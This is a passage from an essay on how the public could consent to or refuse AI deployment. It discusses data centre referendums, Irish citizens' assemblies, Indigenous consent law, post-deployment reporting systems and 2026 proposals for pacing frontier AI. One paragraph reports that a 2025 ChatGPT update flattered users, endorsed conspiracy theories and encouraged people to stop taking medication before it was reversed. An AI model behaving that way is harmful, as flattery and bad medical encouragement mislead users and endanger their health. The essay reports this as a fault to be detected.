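Courts have also stopped votes from happening. Opponents of a data centre zone in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 signatures for a referendum and collected 21,029 valid ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A judge then ruled that the county's charter does not allow a referendum on an ordinance (Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). In Emporia, Kansas, a court let a ban go on the ballot but suspended its legal effect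 whatever the result. Elected officials can also block a refusal, as Maine's governor, Janet Mills, did in April 2026 when she vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for one project already under way, the Rockefeller Institute reports.

### Why a vote on construction is not a vote on AI

The voters were mostly deciding about their own neighbourhoods. Campaigners talked about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, and those objections would apply almost as well to a data centre that only streamed films. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll which found that 76 percent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. A voter can hold that view and still use a chatbot every day, while another may fear AI but want the tax revenue.

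A local ban also doesn't keep AI out of the town. If Prologis never finishes its building, employers in Trenton can still screen applicants with a model that runs in another state. The ban could affect AI only by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. That effect might become large, since Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. But voters would have caused it through decisions about land, without choosing which uses of AI to give up.

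In November 1978, Austria held a national vote on whether to start up a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The no side won with 50.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The station never ran, and parliament passed a law against nuclear power the following month. The vote met most of the conditions for public consent because it followed a long national debate and had a fixed date, and the government accepted the result. But it could not stop Czechoslovakia from building reactors near the border, and a country that refused an AI system would have the same difficulty with systems abroad.

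### Assemblies followed by a vote

Voters in a referendum may know little about the question. Ireland has reduced this problem by sending some questions to a randomly chosen assembly before the whole country votes on them.

In 2013 an Irish convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended allowing same-sex couples to marry. The government put the change to a referendum in 2015, and 62 percent voted for it. Since 1983 the constitution had also given a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, and politicians had avoided the issue of abortion for years. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on it, and 64 percent of the members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and the government published the law it intended to pass if the constitution changed. In May 2018, 66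 percent of voters voted to remove the clause.

The assembly prepared a question and some arguments but left the decision to the voters, which avoids Lafont's objection that a sample has no authority over everyone else. The voters also had the power to refuse. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 percent rejected a proposal from the same convention to lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, and 74 percent voted against that amendment.

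Ireland's constitution requires a referendum on every amendment, so the government could not have amended it to legalise same-sex marriage without a vote. But the government does not have to act on an assembly's recommendations. The 2013 convention that recommended same-sex marriage also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and no government has held a referendum on that.

This procedure would suit some questions about AI. For example, an assembly could work out whether public bodies may deny someone benefits without a human decision, and the country could then vote on the resulting clause. A clause covering the effects of a general-purpose model would be harder to write. The United States has no national referendum, although many states allow voters to propose and pass laws.

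### Free, prior and informed consent

International law already has a form of collective consent. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means that the people have been given the relevant information and understand it. They decide through their own representative institutions. The declaration forbids states to take some actions, such as moving a people off its land, without consent.

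Such a declaration does not bind states by itself, and its effect depends on national laws and courts. In India, the mining company Vedanta wanted to extract bauxite from the Niyamgiri hills, which the Dongria Kondh people hold sacred. In 2013 the Supreme Court, relying on a law about forest dwellers, ruled that the village councils should decide whether the mine would infringe their religious and community rights. All twelve councils that the state consulted opposed the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in January 2014.

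Elsewhere the right to refuse has often become only a right to be consulted. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2004 that the government's duty to consult gives Indigenous peoples no veto while their land claims remain unproven. In the Philippines, where a 1997 law requires consent, communities have repeatedly accused companies of signing agreements with leaders the communities had not chosen. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Ecuador for not consulting the Sarayaku people before letting an oil company explore their territory, where the company left more than a tonne of explosives in the forest.

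Indigenous peoples' right to give or withhold consent rests on self-determination and a history of dispossession, so it does not simply extend to a chatbot's customers. It also assumes an identifiable people with its own institutions. But it shows that the law can let a community give or withhold permission as a group, and it bears directly on some AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of recorded speech from its community to build language tools, and refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. OpenAI nevertheless trained its speech recognition model Whisper on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech from other sources. Te Hiku Media could withhold its own archive, but no institution had the power to refuse the use of the language as a whole.

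### Consent by assembly

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", whose members would be chosen at random from the people affected by a use of personal data. The members would hear from different sides, discuss the matter, and decide whether the group consents and on what conditions. The paper argues that this would work where individual consent cannot, for instance when a camera records passers-by or a company wants to train a model on data it collected years ago for another purpose.

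They developed the idea through two imagined cases, one in which an assembly replaces the consent notices on websites and one in which it decides about training generative AI. They have not yet run an assembly. Their evidence that people can settle such matters includes a study in which participants negotiating privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5 percent of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average. Agreeing on a privacy setting is a much smaller task than deciding whether a company may train on a country's photographs.

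The proposal goes further than a deliberative poll because the members would decide rather than advise, so it needs a law behind it. The EU's data protection law defines consent as an expression of the individual's own wishes, so an assembly's "yes" would not count as consent today. A legislature could give an assembly's decision legal force, as legislatures have done for juries, and still let individuals opt out. It would also have to decide what a company must do after a "no". If an assembly refused to allow training on data that a model had already been trained on, it would be asking the company to retrain the model.

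### How far a "no" binds

Ovadya and colleagues' *Democracy Levels* framework distinguishes processes that give advice from those that hold power. It describes how much of a decision a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management, has handed over. The examples in the table are only approximate fits.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | Most releases of AI models |
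| 1 | Informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer | Meta's forums |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a set procedure | Maine's moratorium, which the governor vetoed |
| 3 | Produces a binding decision | Austria's vote on Zwentendorf |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, and binds | Irish votes on constitutional amendments |
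| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | A democratic constitution that its citizens can amend |

A public refusal has some force at level 2 and above, and it cannot be overruled at level 3 and above. At level 3 the authority still chooses whether to ask the public, but at level 4 it must ask. Janesville's rule about large developments is an American example of level 4. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that one company could be at different levels for different decisions, such as level 2 for releasing a model and level 4 for the document describing how the model should behave. Before a process moves up a level, its participants need to represent the population and understand the issue, and the authority has to be able to bind itself to the result.

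Facebook tried something like level 3. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to accept the result if more than 30 percent of active users took part. In the last such vote, in December 2012, nearly 670,000 people voted and 88 percent rejected the company's changes, including one to abolish the voting system. Facebook had about a billion users, so the threshold it had set was around 300 million. Because turnout was far below that, Facebook was not bound by the result and adopted the changes.

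### Challenging a decision and withdrawing consent

People who cannot refuse a deployment in advance may still be able to challenge it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that company-run deliberation tends to exclude some people and leave contentious subjects off the agenda. They want outsiders to be able to contest a company's decisions, which they say requires groups with the capacity to organise, divided power, and information that the company does not control.

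American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the contract that ended the strike forbids studios to make writers use AI. The writers refused this use of AI as a group, and their union can take a studio to arbitration for breaking the agreement. Most people affected by AI have no union or employer in common. Dividing power inside a company is also difficult. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

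Cohen and Suzor recognise that some protest will always happen outside formal channels. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled individual driverless cars for a few minutes by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. That October, California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless car company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. The department could do so because the state had required permission to deploy the cars.

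Withdrawing consent also requires knowing what has gone wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the complaints worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. A less visible fault that harmed a small group might never have attracted attention.

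Dai and colleagues propose a standing system in which anyone affected by an AI product, including loan applicants and patients as well as users, can report a bad experience. An administrator would look for patterns in the combined reports and act when they met certain conditions. The administrator could be the developer, a hospital that has bought the product, or an outside body such as a government agency. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different products, and these are too varied to reveal a fault in any one product.

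One model for an AI reporting system is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By the following July the system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction after vaccination. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Officials with authority over vaccines had acted on evidence from parents. If a developer ran the reporting system for its own AI, the public would be relying on the company to withdraw its own product, as ChatGPT's users did in 2025. A reporting system would let the public withdraw consent only if enough reports obliged somebody to suspend the product.

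### Who would set the pace of AI

In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to say that development should slow down. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that a handful of executives and officials were making the decisions without political accountability, and that few people had described a more democratic alternative. The proposals made that autumn differ mainly in who would set the limit on development.

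Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company's systems. Altman made the same promise within hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading labs to assess risks, undergo outside testing and have evaluators on the inside, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

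On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab that wanted to pass a limit would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

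perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A model that always gave the correct one a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that labs could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity would also be a poor basis for a public vote, because it doesn't measure a model's effects on jobs, weapons or surveillance, and voters would need someone to explain what a model with a given perplexity could do.

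| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What binds the labs | Where the public enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman, September | Each lab, with independent evaluators inside | Their own promises | Nowhere directly |
| Amodei, November | Congress, and the officials who apply the law | A statute, with power to block training | Through elections and the passage of the law |
| Altman and Brockman, November | The labs together | Their agreement | Only if a government adopts or enforces the limits |
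| Landemore and Tang, September | Labs and governments, with an assembly as witness | Confidence that rivals are also holding back | As members of the assembly |

Amodei's November plan comes closest to public consent because a legislature would pass the law on a known date and could repeal it. Officials would refuse on the public's behalf, under published rules instead of the unpublished framework the administration has used since the summer. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also leave time for public comment, if the law provided for it. Altman and Brockman's plan could start sooner because it needs no statute. But an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless a government approved it, so elected officials would probably have to be involved anyway.

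### A world assembly, and rival states

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, explain why promises between labs are not enough. Labs are racing one another, as are governments, and the American labs justify their race by pointing to China. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. No hunter prefers the hare, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after it.

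Suppose that two countries each choose whether to pace AI or race. If both pace, each gets 4. A country that races while the other paces gets 3, because its lead is useful but dangerous. If both race, each gets 2, and a country that paces alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival will pace, the expected results are:

Pace: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

Race: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Each country does better by slowing down if it thinks the probability that the other will also slow down is above two-thirds. With that much confidence, neither has to be forced. Landemore and Tang think such confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the labs choose, and who apply the labs' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that is representative of humanity and independent of both labs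 and governments.

Their argument depends on a shared slowdown being worth more than a lead. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would give 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever the rival does, and no witness could help. President Trump seems to see it that way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might still persuade people that an unsafe lead is worth little. In five American polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 percent thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the polls did not settle what Americans would accept if China raced ahead. In its introduction to an October interview with Tang, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) likewise notes that polls give only broad indications of how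 people would judge particular proposals.

The danger from rivals is a good argument to put to voters, but it does not justify bypassing them. A country could consent to fast development because it feared China more than accidents. The harder problem is that a free vote binds only democracies. An assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. The Chinese members might not be able to speak against their government safely, and an American president would have little reason to defer to a body with four Americans. Landemore and Tang can reply that the assembly would serve as a witness, which only needs to be believed. Such an assembly could expose a broken promise but could not stop a lab by voting no.

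Landemore (2023), with Tang and another co-author, argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, which would start with climate change. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is designing local assemblies that could feed into the UN's talks on AI governance.

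### Speed, cost and capture

Assemblies are slow. Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, and the vote on abortion came nineteen months later. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026, too quickly for an assembly to examine each one. An emergency like the one behind the June order to Anthropic leaves even less time.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) addresses this by limiting what an assembly does. Diagnosing a technical failure requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information, so experts should do it. An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear and for what purpose. It can also set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials kept to them. If such rules had existed in June, an assembly could have specified what kind of danger justified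 an order like the one to Anthropic. Officials could still have acted that evening, and the public would later have learned whether they had followed the rules.

An assembly would still depend on experts to estimate the risk. If it accepted a small risk and the estimate then rose, as Anthropic's own rating did in August, its consent would not cover the higher risk. Its decision would therefore need to expire on a set date or at a set level of risk. Ovadya and colleagues allow a binding decision to last for two years or until a model reaches a particular score.

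Cost is less of an obstacle. France budgeted around €5 million for a convention of 150 citizens on climate policy, which began in 2019, while Prologis had spent more than $42 million on one unfinished data centre. National referendums are more expensive, but countries can hold them on the same day as an election. People lose more by waiting for a decision, mostly when it has to come before a release. Rules for whole classes of system would spread that loss over many products.

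Companies can try to influence any of these procedures. Assembly members are hard to lobby because they are chosen by lottery and never seek re-election, but whoever runs the assembly chooses the experts and the questions. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise a global deliberation, because their products could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. That would solve the problem of scale, but it would also let the companies set the agenda when the public judges their products.

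Money can also influence elections. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Brockman, and its allies spent millions of dollars on the 2026 races and achieved little. But those voters could picture a data center next door. Advertising would have more influence in a campaign about perplexity limits or risk thresholds, because few people could check the ads' claims against their own experience.

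Voters can remove officials who they think serve a company's interests over the public's. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents voted in November to recall the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project. The recall did not by itself cancel the approvals the officials had given.
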